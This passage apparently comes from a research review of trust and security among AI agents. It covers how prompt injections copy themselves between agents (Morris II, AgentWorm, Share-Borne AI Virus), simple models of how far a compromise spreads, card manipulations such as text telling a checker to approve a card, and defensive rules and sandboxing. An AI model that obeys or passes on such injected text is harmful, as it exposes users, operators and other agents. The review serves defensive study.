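There is no clear evidence that newer or more capable models are better at judging which agents to believe. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Lupinacci and colleagues' or Triedman and colleagues' attacks on late-2026 models, so the best-known success rates describe systems that are several generations old. Srinivasan and colleagues found that a more capable model could have a larger gap on one task and a smaller one on another. In Chen's game, the more capable models were the ones that stopped checking, which helps if the partner is honest and hurts if it is waiting to cheat. *The Troy Moment* (2026), which gave teams of three agents a shared message board, found that models differed systematically in how they interpreted and acted on the same evidence, so a result for one model is a poor guide to how another will behave.

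Even a good result on an old attack would prove little, because attackers can change their wording. In the first version of Lupinacci and colleagues' paper, Claude 4 Sonnet was the only model to resist the command from all three sources. In the revision, at least one of the six prompts worked on it from each source, and four worked when they came from another agent. The six prompts were fixed in advance, so an attacker who could study T's defences and keep adjusting the text would probably do better.

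The staged tasks may also exaggerate the danger because many of the agents could run any command on their computer without approval, while most of the public-facing agents that Reid and colleagues described had narrow jobs and strict limits. A hotel agent that can only quote prices and reserve rooms can't install malware, though it could still be persuaded to reserve a room for free.

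## Models and experiments on how a compromise spreads

Suppose an attacker has persuaded H to reserve a room for free. The hotel loses a night's income, but the harm can spread further because H also sends messages to many travel agents, holds credentials that P accepts, and may recommend another hotel's agent when its own hotel is full. Any agent or service that relies on these messages, credentials or recommendations, directly or through others, is downstream of H.

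### Three routes to other agents

In the content route, a compromise spreads through H's messages, which may carry prompt injections. Every agent that reads the messages is exposed, even if it only reads a summary weeks later. H's signatures on the messages are genuine, so checking them won't reveal an injection, and the damage depends on what each agent can still do after reading a stranger's text.

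On the credential route, the attacker takes H's tokens or keys and uses them elsewhere. The services that accept those credentials are downstream, and so are the people whose money or data the credentials unlock. In an incident OpenAI reported in 2026, agents attacked Hugging Face using third parties' publicly exposed credentials. Narrow authority, proof of possession and short token lifetimes limit this route.

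A compromise that spreads through vouching starts with an issuer or a registry. An attacker who controls one can make false agents look genuine to everyone who trusts that issuer or registry, including agents that have never exchanged a message with it. Restricting which names an issuer may certify limits the damage. A public log like the one in ANS also helps, but others can notice a false entry only after someone has added it.

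### A simple model of spread

Suppose each compromised agent sends messages to b new agents, and each recipient becomes compromised with probability p. Each compromised agent then compromises bp others on average. If bp is below 1, the expected total, including the first agent, is

1 + bp + (bp)² + (bp)³ + … = 1 / (1 − bp)

With b = 3, the tipping point is p = 1/3. At p = 0.3, bp is 0.9 and the expected total is 10. At p = 0.5, bp is 1.5, so each step produces 1.5 times as many new cases as the one before. The tenth step alone would add about 58 agents, and growth continues until the network runs out of agents to compromise.

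A modest defence can make a large difference near the tipping point. Reducing p from 0.3 to 0.2 cuts the expected total from 10 to 2.5.

These figures are averages, and individual outbreaks vary a lot. With p = 0.3, about a third of outbreaks never get past the first agent. Even with p = 0.5, about 24% die out by chance. An operator who has seen two or three attacks die out therefore can't conclude that the next one will too.

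The model also assumes that every message goes to a new agent. Real networks contain loops, so some messages go to agents that are already compromised, and growth slows earlier than the formula predicts. Loops can also bring the attack back to an agent that its operator has just cleaned.

Hubs cause a larger error. Suppose every agent has four links, so that an agent compromised through one link can pass the attack on through the other three. With p = 0.3, bp is 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. Now suppose nine agents in ten have two links and the tenth has 22. The average is still four, but messages reach the well-connected agents much more often. An agent at the end of a randomly chosen link has 13 links on average, which leaves 12 for passing the attack on, so bp is 3.6. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) notes that results on spreading through networks with hubs are classical. These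 results suggest protecting registries, marketplaces and large booking agents first.

### Compromise at the root and at a leaf

The damage also depends on where in a delegation chain the attacker gets in. Suppose a company books travel through 17 agents: a root agent with a budget of €1,200, four delegates, and three leaf agents below each delegate. If the company narrows authority at each step, a delegate can spend €300 and a leaf can spend €100. If it doesn't, every agent holds a copy of the root's token.

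| First agent compromised | Agents below it | Attacker can spend, without narrowing | Attacker can spend, with narrowing | Expected number compromised through messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 16 | €1,200 | €1,200 | 6.0 |
| Delegate | 3 | €1,200 | €300 | 4.9 |
| Leaf | 0 | €1,200 | €100 | 3.2 |

If an attacker compromises one of the 17 agents at random, narrowing cuts the average amount at risk from €1,200 to €212. Narrowing does not reduce the amount at risk if the compromised agent is the root.

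The last column assumes that each agent passes the attack to each neighbour with probability 0.5. Authority passes only down the tree, but text also travels up it, because agents report their results to the agents above them. A compromised leaf can spend only €100, but the attack has a one in four chance of reaching the root's model, which controls the whole budget. A system that narrows credentials therefore also needs a rule about what the root may do with its subordinates' reports.

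### How long the attacker has

An attacker who controls an agent, and so can keep renewing its token, has until the operator notices. The last token may then remain valid for its full lifetime, unless services check for cancellation. The damage window is therefore up to the detection time plus the token lifetime:

| Time to detect the attack | Five-minute tokens | 24-hour tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 24 hours 10 minutes |
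| 6 hours | 6 hours 5 minutes | 30 hours |

Short-lived tokens help most when detection is fast. Fast detection matters even more when a compromise spreads through content, because text in an agent's memory doesn't expire. If each compromised agent compromises an average of 1.5 others per step (bp = 1.5) and each step takes an hour, the expected number of compromised agents is about 5 after two hours and 32 after six.

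### The first self-copying prompts

Three demonstrations from 2024 showed that injected text could copy itself from agent to agent. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) presented Morris II, which spread between email assistants that stored incoming mail and retrieved relevant messages when drafting new ones. A hostile email contained instructions for the assistant to copy those same instructions into its draft, and the recipient's assistant then stored them. The first tests used ChatGPT 4.0, Gemini Pro and the open model LLaVA, according to *Researchers Create Self Replicating Worm for GenAI Systems*.

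An updated study used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in one configuration, about one in five generated emails compromised a new assistant. At that rate, an outbreak grows if each compromised assistant writes to more than five new recipients. The emails also leaked private data to other users along the chain, but there was no general channel for sending it back to the attacker.

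Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, attacked teams of agents that passed work in sequence from a document reader to a writer. They ran the teams on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 120 user requests and three kinds of document. The attack's success rate was about 20% lower when agents could see only part of the message history than when they shared all of it. When agents saw only part of the history, an injected prompt that didn't copy itself rarely got past the second agent.

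They also simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. When one agent started out compromised, the prompt reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after 4.7 turns on average, and all 50 in the largest after about 11. It spread fast at first, then slowed as fewer uncompromised agents remained. Each agent retrieved only a few memories at a time, partly according to how important its model had rated them, and the spread depended on the prompt manipulating that rating. Without the manipulation, the number of compromised agents quickly fell to zero.

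*Agent Smith*, by Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), simulated up to a million agents that could process images, and reported that a single image could spread among them exponentially fast. If every compromised agent compromised one more in each round, compromising a million agents would take 20 rounds. In Morris II and similar attacks, memory stores exact copies of incoming text or images, so the agent's software does much of the copying, and the attacker doesn't have to persuade each agent to repeat a message accurately, which is harder.

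### Tests on agents that remember

The 2026 experiments mostly used agents that keep files from one session to the next. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running personal agents, some of these files hold the agent's standing instructions, which OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. An attack that gets into one of those files can survive a restart.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked unmodified OpenClaw agents on an isolated network in *AgentWorm*. A trial counted as a success only if the victim saved the attacker's instructions, carried them out after a restart and then sent them to another agent. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials on five models, with rates ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5.

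The instructions reached the victim through a web page, a direct message, or a "skill", an add-on that a compromised agent recommended from a public marketplace. The web page worked in 51% of trials, the direct message in 55% and the skill in 82%. The skill combines the content and vouching routes, since the marketplace listing makes the add-on look legitimate. Most web pages and direct messages failed against GLM-5, but the skill worked 90% of the time.

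Zhang and colleagues then projected the spread through 40,000 OpenClaw agents, assuming that each contacts five others per cycle. This gives a bp of 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5 and 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5, so an outbreak would grow with either model. But these values depend on the assumed five contacts and on success rates that allowed up to three attempts of eight messages each. They also acknowledge that other traffic and human observers would slow a real outbreak.

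In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied instructions that spread by ordinary persuasion. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite candidate texts and kept the versions that spread best. In one set-up, six agents shared a programming project. Harmful ideas spread less readily than harmless ones, and few reached the team when the first agent could contact only one colleague.

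In the other set-up, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history afterwards. Texts that made agents perform an action, such as deleting a user's files, kept spreading at a steady rate from one pair to the next. An agent that had stored the text in its standing instructions compromised its next partner 55% of the time. The rate was 17% if the text was in another file, mostly because the agent didn't mention it. An outbreak grows if each compromised agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of compromising each one, so two new partners would be enough at the 55% rate and about six at the 17% rate.

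More capable models were not reliably more resistant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on any of these texts, but GPT-5.4 was roughly as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The method also failed on a copy of Moltbook, a social network for agents, where the agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found attempts to spread texts this way but no evidence of a very successful one.

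*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) removed direct contact between agents altogether. Each simulated person had a private assistant, and people passed files to one another as part of their work. To spread, hostile instructions had to survive in one assistant's memory, enter a file it later wrote for some other purpose, and then get into the memory of an assistant that read that file. The attacker also ran an outside service that restored the instructions when an assistant sent it a new file. The main test used 36 scenarios with 3 to 12 assistants each:

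| Model | Assistants that took up the attacker's goal | Runs that reached a fourth assistant in a chain | Estimated chance that a chain continues at each hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 71% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 98% |

In larger scenarios with 30 assistants and three hostile files, the attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 77% of those running the other models. Each assistant compromised early on went on to compromise 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. The number of compromised assistants grew steadily, by about one every two time steps, rather than accelerating as the simple model predicts. The pace was limited because most files that clean assistants read were harmless.

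Hubs caused most of the spread. About half of the compromised assistants passed the attack to nobody, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of transmissions. One file directly compromised 14 assistants over 41 time steps.

Since 2024, attackers have become able to use agents' lasting memory and to automate the search for text that spreads. This search is more expensive against stronger models. The attack on GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 development runs, and the researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the expense. Self-copying text can also arise without a deliberate search. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI has reported that such injections emerged while it was training its models against attacks, although they affected only simulated tools.

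*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes worms that spread between different agent frameworks through saved files. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports tests, inside a contained network, of a worm that uses a language model to devise a new attack for each computer.

Some evidence also suggests that p can be very low. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which about 2,000 people sent 6,000 emails to an OpenClaw assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, trying to extract a secret. None succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the success rate was probably below 1 in 2,000. But the assistant had explicit rules against such requests, and the challenge tested leaks, so it is weaker evidence of whether the assistant would repeat a stranger's text in its own files.

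### Warnings, labels and what they cost

The easiest defences to add change what the model reads. Lee and Tiwari labelled each agent's reply so that the next agent could tell it from a user's request. Neither the label nor existing defences stopped the spread alone, but combinations of the two worked well.

Zhang and colleagues tested the kinds of written rules that OpenClaw's users already share, on four of their five models. Each row adds a rule to those above it:

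| Rules in the agent's instructions | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Be careful with outside content | 55% |
| Treat text from others as data | 53% |
| Never change your own instructions at others' request | 37% |

A rule to treat other agents' text as data gave almost no more protection than general caution. On the marketplace route, the attack's success rate rose from 65% to 75%, though with 60 trials for each figure this could be chance. The rule usually failed because the attacker's text was also in the model's instructions, and the model followed whichever was more specific.

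Papadopoulos and colleagues got a much better result by adding a paragraph that warned agents about self-spreading ideas. Transmission stopped almost completely. They couldn't develop a text that overcame the warning, and some warned agents even persuaded compromised ones to delete the attacker's text. The two studies used different models, and Zhang and colleagues' attacker could try repeatedly and use marketplace add-ons. A warning is easy to add, so T's operator should include one, but Zhang and colleagues' study is closer to what a persistent attacker would do.

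Another defence checks text before an agent saves it. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a classifier flagged instructions that seemed to come from someone other than the user. It caught every hostile memory from the main attack, but also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. At that rate, discarding flagged memories would annoy users by losing one in six of their standing requests, and asking the user about each would take time. The result doesn't show how well the classifier would detect text written to evade it.

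*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) points out that many defences work inside one agent and do not address what happens when that agent's output becomes another agent's trusted input. The paper also cites a survey that found no single defence combining trustworthiness, usefulness and speed. Chu's *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions.

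### Containing an outbreak

Limits outside the model are more reliable, but they have to block the steps that spread the attack. When Zhang and colleagues allowed only a short list of harmless commands, the attacker's commands never ran. The agents still saved the attacker's instructions in 75% of trials and passed them on in 70%, exposing other agents while showing no obvious signs of compromise.

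Running all of an agent's tools in a sandbox, an isolated space whose contents disappear after the session, cut the success rate of every stage of the attack to zero. It also prevents the agent from making lasting changes to its own instructions, including useful ones. None of the active deployments that Zhang and colleagues examined used the sandbox. Manual approval has a more visible drawback, which is the time it takes. One operator reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands, and then relaxed the setting.

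Isolating or resetting a suspect agent helps only while it stays clean. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models this by letting a reset agent become susceptible again. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the hostile files stayed in circulation, so clearing an assistant's memory wouldn't end the outbreak. In Zhang and colleagues' projection, 37% to 58% of agents stayed compromised even if operators cleaned half of the affected agents each cycle. The same cleaning ended the outbreak when each agent contacted only one other per cycle, but not when it contacted two.

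That projection supports limiting fan-out, the number of agents that any one agent can contact. Doing so makes chains longer, however. If the company in the earlier example let each agent manage at most two others, its 17 agents would need four levels below the root instead of two. Each extra level adds delay and another chance to garble a message. Screening the most widely read files and agents may have fewer drawbacks, since they cause most of the spread.

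A company that suspects a delegate can cancel its credential and those of the three agents below it, which stops four agents from spending and leaves 13 working. If it suspects the root, it has to stop all 17. None of these experiments tested cancellation during an outbreak, and it would work only on the credential route. An agent without a valid token may still have the attacker's text in its memory, and could spread that text again once it gets a new token. The company also has to contact outsiders that received its agents' messages, because it can't clean their memories.

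### When many agents fail together

A simple model treats each agent's compromise as independent of every other's. Suppose 100 travel agents receive the same hostile message and each has a 30% chance of obeying it. If they respond independently, about 30 will obey, and the chance that more than half do is below 1 in 10,000. If they all run the same model with the same instructions, and there is a 30% chance that the message works on it, the expected number is still 30, but there is a 30% chance that all 100 obey.

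Real agents fall between these extremes, because their instructions, tools and conversations differ. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* uses independence only as a baseline, since shared prompts and model versions can make failures cluster. *Share-Borne AI Virus* ran every assistant in a scenario on the same model and developed its attack text for that model, which is close to the worst case. The attack might have spread less among assistants running different models.

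A check by a second agent is also weaker when both agents run the same model. If T and a reviewing agent each miss an attack 30% of the time, and their misses are independent, the attack gets past both 9% of the time. If they run the same model and have the same blind spot, it could get past both as much as 30% of the time.

Mixing models can push an outbreak below the tipping point. With b = 3 and p = 0.5, bp is 1.5 and an outbreak grows. If half of the contacts run a model that ignores the attack, bp falls to 0.75 and the expected total is four compromised agents. The operator then has to test and update two models, and an attacker who needs only one victim has two models to try.

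Agents built on different software can share the same weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues adapted their marketplace attack to Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework, and it worked in 57% of trials, compared with 91% on OpenClaw with the same model. Hermes scans add-ons for suspicious commands, but the adapted attacks passed the scan.

A flaw in a shared protocol library can affect many agents without spreading from one to another. If T and thousands of other agents use the same code to check signatures, and that code accepts a forged one, an impostor posing as H can deceive all of them on the same day. Limiting fan-out wouldn't help, because no victim has to contact another. Sharing the library makes the repair easier, since one corrected version can protect every agent whose operator installs it.

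## What measurements of deployed agents show

How far a hostile message or a faulty library can spread depends on the number of agents that strangers can reach. Researchers have started to count agents on websites that publish Agent Cards and in public blockchain registries.

### A search of 36 million domains

In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million registered domains for Agent Cards. They took the domains from the March 2026 index of Common Crawl, an archive of the web, and kept a card only if it had all eight fields that version 1.0 of A2A requires. That left 310 cards, about one for every 116,000 domains.

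The true number of public cards is probably higher. The search looked at registered domains, such as hotel.example, so it could have missed cards on subdomains, such as bookings.hotel.example. The check may also have excluded working agents whose cards followed an older version of A2A.

Two annotators independently labelled every card benign, suspicious or malicious, based only on its text. They agreed on 300 of the 310. Since most cards are harmless, they would have agreed on about 84% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed less often about which cards were suspicious. At least one annotator chose that label for 32 cards, and both did for 22. After they discussed their disagreements, the final count was 282 benign cards, 27 suspicious and one malicious, so 9% were suspicious or malicious.

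The malicious card appears to belong to a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein, whose description tells other agents to recommend it first. This is closer to pushy advertising than to theft. The labels also don't show whether any of the agents behave honestly. A hotel agent with a clean card, for example, could still steal deposits.

### What 310 cards say about private use

The search provides very little evidence about private use of A2A, because a company that uses A2A among its own agents, or with a few partners, has no reason to put a card at a public address. The site veda.ng, which audited both A2A and MCP in August 2026, counted about 14 million downloads of A2A's Python package in 30 days, or roughly 45,000 for every card in the search. But automated systems often download a package again each time they build a program, so this figure doesn't show how many companies or agents use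 A2A. In Reid and colleagues' consultations, companies rarely connected agents deliberately, which suggests that private use may be modest too.

veda.ng also looked for cards on 28 large consumer and business sites and found none. Between 12 and 14 of those sites did publish llms.txt, a text file that tells language models how to read a site. Large sites are evidently willing to publish files for AI systems when the risk is low. An Agent Card is riskier because it points to a live agent, which strangers can then attack or use to run up bills.

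The public count does matter for T. If T knows only a hotel's domain, it will almost never find a card there, so it needs a registry, a marketplace or an earlier arrangement.

### Ten ways to manipulate a card

T's model reads H's card before T sends H anything, so a false card alone can influence T's choice of partner. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe ten manipulations in three groups. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest detection rates among nine language models they tested as card checkers.

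| Aim | Manipulation | What a dishonest hotel's card might contain | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence selection | Indirect injection | An instruction to any model that reads the card | 52–100% |
| | Ranking manipulation | Boasts without support, such as an invented satisfaction rate | 17–100% |
| | Evaluator manipulation | Text that tells a security checker to approve the card | 20–97% |
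| Misrepresent abilities | Skill deception | A "booking" skill that really collects card numbers | 13–98% |
| | Skill chaining | Two skills that are harmless separately but not together | 25–98% |
| | Out-of-context skills | An offer to transfer cryptocurrency | 18–100% |
| Evade detection | Unicode tricks | Look-alike letters that disguise certain words | 43–100% |
| | Context pollution | Long harmless text around an instruction | 48–97% |
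| | URL pivot | An address that resembles the hotel's but leads elsewhere | 53–100% |
| | Metadata gaps | Missing or contradictory details | 27–98% |

### Testing a card checker

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also built a checker, SECCARD, for T's operator to run before T's model sees a card. Ordinary code first checks that the required fields are present. Fixed rules then convert look-alike letters to normal ones and add up points for warning signs, such as commands, superlatives, private network addresses and skills that don't fit the description. SECCARD labels a card suspicious at 3 to 7 points and malicious at 8 or more.

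A separate language model, the judge, also assesses what the text means. It has no tools or memory, so a card that fools it can cause a wrong verdict but nothing else. The judge sees at most 6 kilobytes of each card, which is enough for over 95% of the cards found on the web. In longer cards, only the fixed rules can catch problems in the remaining text.

To test the judge, the researchers took 60 benign cards from the web and made ten altered copies of each, one for each manipulation. Each copy kept the rest of the original card, so a judge that accepted the original and rejected the copy was probably reacting to the attack. GPT-5.5, used as the judge, caught 97.0% of the 600 attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the 60 original cards.

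Those figures are for the judge alone, without the fixed rules. The 1.7% false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because it comes from a single card out of 60. On the 310 cards from the web, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 deficient ones and flagged 14 of the 282 benign ones (5.0%), so more than a third of its alarms were false.

The choice of model made a large difference:

- Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite flagged only two of the benign cards from the web and caught 23 of the 28 deficient ones, but it missed 31% of the planted attacks.
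- Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 deficient cards but also flagged 46% of the benign ones. A registry that used it to decide admission would turn away almost half of its honest applicants.
- On another 260 hostile cards, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from scratch, the detection rate ranged from 26% for Mistral Nemo to 92% for GPT-5.5.

A real attacker could keep rewriting a card until it passed. The experiment also doesn't measure how often T would choose an agent with a manipulated card. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar in which manipulated cards did redirect agents to an attacker's address, but the size of this danger in an actual registry is unknown.

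### How ERC-8004 works

A blockchain registry gives T another place to look. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. ERC-8004 is a proposed Ethereum standard for agents that have no earlier reason to trust each other. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, published the first draft in August 2025 as an extension of A2A, and the contracts, which are programs that run on the ledger, went live on 29 January 2026. The standard describes three registries:

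| Registry | What it records | Who may write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A number for each agent and a link to a file that lists its services, such as its Agent Card | Anyone can register an agent. Its owner, or an operator the owner appoints, can change the entry. |
| Reputation | Feedback, made up of a number, two optional labels and an optional link to evidence | Any account except the agent's owner and operators. Anyone can reply. |
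| Validation | Requests for a check of an agent's work, and the results | The agent's owner or operator makes a request, and the validator it names responds. |

A validator might repeat the job with its own money at stake, check a cryptographic proof, or rely on hardware attestation.

An agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell. The sale clears the agent's payment address, but the feedback stays attached to the token's number. A fraudster could therefore buy a well-reviewed hotel agent and inherit its feedback.

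The rules on feedback have become looser. A draft on Ethereum's standards site required an agent to sign a permission before a client could leave feedback. According to the draft, fake reviewers could still inflate a score because a dishonest agent could give them permission. H could also have withheld permission from a guest who seemed likely to complain. The deployed contracts don't require this permission, so agents can't use it to block critics, but anyone can post fake reviews.

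ERC-8004 doesn't handle payments or punish dishonest validators, and according to its draft, the registry can't guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless. It relies on separate services to calculate scores and filter out fake reviewers. Many of these services can compete using the same public data, but T can't safely use the data until someone builds a good scoring service.

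### Most registrations are not working agents

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every entry up to 13 May 2026 in the identity and reputation registries on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains. They found no Validation Registry operating on any of the three.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
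| Agents with no link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

The study's abstract describes the services in the third row as live, but the count includes any service declared in a valid file, so the share of agents that would answer T could be lower. Including services in files that break the standard's format raises the figures only to 3.5%, 5.2% and 15.9%, so the strict definition of a valid file doesn't explain why they are low.

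The reasons differ between the blockchains. On Ethereum, owners registered almost half of the agents in batches, up to 182 in one transaction. On BSC, most agents have a valid file, but the files are often copies. One description of a trading agent appears in 49,187 registrations, nearly all on BSC.

Ownership is also concentrated, with 1% of accounts holding 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum and 54.9% of those on Base. Some platforms register agents for their customers, so this concentration doesn't by itself mean that the agents are fake. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses.

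### Why the scores cannot be compared

Reviewers can enter almost any number and choose their own labels, so the same field holds ratings out of 5 or 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. The standard allows this so that developers can record whatever they find useful.

T can ask for feedback with one label, but the scores under that label may still use different scales. On Ethereum, the label "review" covers both scores out of 5 and scores out of 100. If one guest gives H 4 out of 5 and another gives it 86 out of 100, the registry's average is 45, although both guests were happy.

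Scores also don't carry over between blockchains. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with feedback on both BSC and Base. Nearly all scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, but their Base scores ranged from 40 to 100, and the two sets of scores were not significantly correlated.

The averages are easy to manipulate as well. Because the field accepts such large numbers, one extreme entry can move an average to any level. Limiting entries to between 0 and 100 would help only a little. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, the number of false top ratings needed to raise the average to a target t is

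k = n(t − m) / (100 − t), rounded up

An agent whose four ratings average 80 needs four false ratings to raise its average to 90. Most agents have so few ratings that the median agent needed only one false rating to reach 90. Posting a record cost a median of $0.055 on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

Xiong and colleagues recommend a fixed scale for each label and a median instead of an average. A fraudster needs about as many false ratings as genuine ones to control a median. That would protect an agent with hundreds of honest reviews, but rated agents on Ethereum have an average of two reviews each.

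The standard warns against averaging everyone's feedback, and its summary function requires T to list the reviewers to include. But an agent new to the market doesn't know which reviewers to trust, and Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to rate reviewers don't yet exist.

### Reviewers with the same source of money

A new blockchain account needs currency before it can pay fees, so Xiong and colleagues traced which account first sent currency to each reviewer, then followed the money back to find reviewers with a common source. They flagged these groups as possible coordinated campaigns, or Sybil attacks, and recalculated every agent's score without them.

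| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents that had flagged feedback | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

On Base, only 13.2% of rated agents still had any feedback, compared with 22.1% on BSC and 84.2% on Ethereum.

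A shared source of money doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts. Thousands of unrelated people may get their first currency from the same exchange, and Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts but don't describe excluding exchanges' accounts. The method can also miss a fraudster who funds each account from a different source. The percentages could therefore be too high or too low.

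The behaviour of the largest groups makes the overall finding more convincing. On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, and 73% of those records gave a score of 70. This group wrote about 74% of all feedback on BSC, so most of it would be suspect even if every other flagged reviewer were genuine. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those accounts made no further transactions.

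Flagged feedback didn't always raise agents' scores. Among agents that also had unflagged feedback, removing the flagged records lowered scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but raised them by a median of 9 on BSC. On Ethereum, flagged feedback was most common among rated agents with a valid file and a service, 81% of which had some. T would be most likely to consider these agents.

Genuine customers could in principle prove that they had paid, but at least 98.7% of the records on each blockchain contain neither a payment reference nor a link to a task. On Base, 713 of the 770 records with a payment reference came from flagged reviewers. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a payment reference is weak evidence that feedback is genuine, because reviewers can enter anything in that field.

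Xiong and colleagues matched 669 of the payment references on Base to real transfers, so at least 612 of the flagged records cite a payment that took place. Either fake customers made real payments, or the funding test flagged real customers. If fake customers were paying, the proof of payment that Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring would stop less fraud than it might seem to.

*AgentValve* (2026) proposes a way to authorise payments between agents. It cites these results and instead limits how much trust can flow from honest agents into any part of the network, much like the flow-based scores that Cheng and Friedman analysed.

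Fraudsters had little to gain from manipulating these scores in early 2026. Among agents on Base that had received traceable payments, the median total was $0.70. That was still 259 times the cost of one false review, but Xiong and colleagues did not show that any customer lost money because of a false score.

### Activity off the ledger

*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David's study of Ethereum up to 9 June 2026, found that 95% of registered agents had no recorded client and that agents rarely gave each other feedback. But agents do most of their work off the blockchain, so a busy market could look empty in these records. In a forum discussion of the study, one reply asked whether trust between agents was missing or just not visible on the ledger. OB-David agreed that this was a significant limitation, especially on Ethereum, where high fees discourage people from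 recording anything.

The objection is right about demand, because a hotel agent could serve a thousand guests who never post a review, and the ledger would record no clients. An agent may also post feedback from an ordinary account, so some of the apparent human reviewers in OB-David's data may have been agents.

But activity elsewhere doesn't make the registry more useful to T. If an entry has no link to a file, T can't reach the agent through it, even if the agent is busy. If most of the visible reviews of H come from one funder, T can't use unposted honest reviews to correct for that. Lower fees don't solve the problem either. Transactions are much cheaper on Base than on Ethereum, and Base has 40 times as much feedback, but a larger share of its reviewers were flagged.

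### Downloads, commits and stars

*Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) compares protocols as of 19 November 2026 by package downloads, commits (recorded code changes) and GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. Edwards found that developers had largely settled on MCP for tools and A2A for communication between agents, but that there was no clear winner among the many approaches to identity and delegation. Heavily announced specifications were often not widely used.

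Web Bot Auth had the most downloads of the identity projects, but it does not establish whom an agent acts for or what that person authorised.

Edwards heads two identity companies, Authrty and cheqd, and so has a commercial interest in concluding that identity remains unsettled. But the comparison is more credible because it reports that the leading project doesn't use decentralised identifiers or verifiable credentials, which the foundation hosting the article promotes. Edwards acknowledges, though, that some of the adoption data is thin or comes from vendors.

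veda.ng's August audit gives a sense of scale for the two leading protocols. In 30 days, developers and automated systems downloaded MCP's Python package 328 million times, compared with 14 million for A2A's, and MCP's JavaScript package 198 million times. The audit counted only 803 JavaScript downloads for A2A, but it checked a single package called "a2a" and may have missed others.

Downloads, commits and stars are all poor substitutes for measuring use. Some downloads are automatic repeats, and others happen because a program includes the package without its developers having chosen it. Commits show that people are working on the code, and stars show that people noticed it. MCP and A2A also do different jobs, so MCP's lead doesn't mean that it beat A2A.

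### How agents choose is hidden

Observers can establish what operators have published and what is publicly reachable. They can show that an agent's card contains a misleading claim, that a registration doesn't lead to a working agent, or that 20 reviewers had the same funder. But they can't see whether an agent read the card, ignored the score or asked a person before paying.

Xiong and colleagues could not always check whether a reviewer had paid the agent under review, because many payments went through a shared holding account that didn't record which agent the money was for. Even a traceable payment doesn't show why the customer chose that agent.

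Experiments can reveal some of how agents choose which agents to hire. *CoopEval*, for example, found that models respond badly to information about reputation. But the choices in these experiments are artificial. To learn how deployed agents choose, researchers would need operators' logs of the candidates each agent considered, what it read about them and which one it hired. Operators have reason to keep these logs private, because they contain customers' requests and could help sellers work out how to get hired.

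## Reported vulnerabilities and breaches involving trusted agents

Operators rarely publish their agents' logs, so outsiders mostly learn how a trusted agent failed after an attacker exploits it or a researcher reports a weakness. Attackers carried out two of the cases below, the theft of tokens from the chat agent Drift and the takeover of the certificate authority DigiNotar. In the other cases, researchers showed what an attacker could have done and named no victims.

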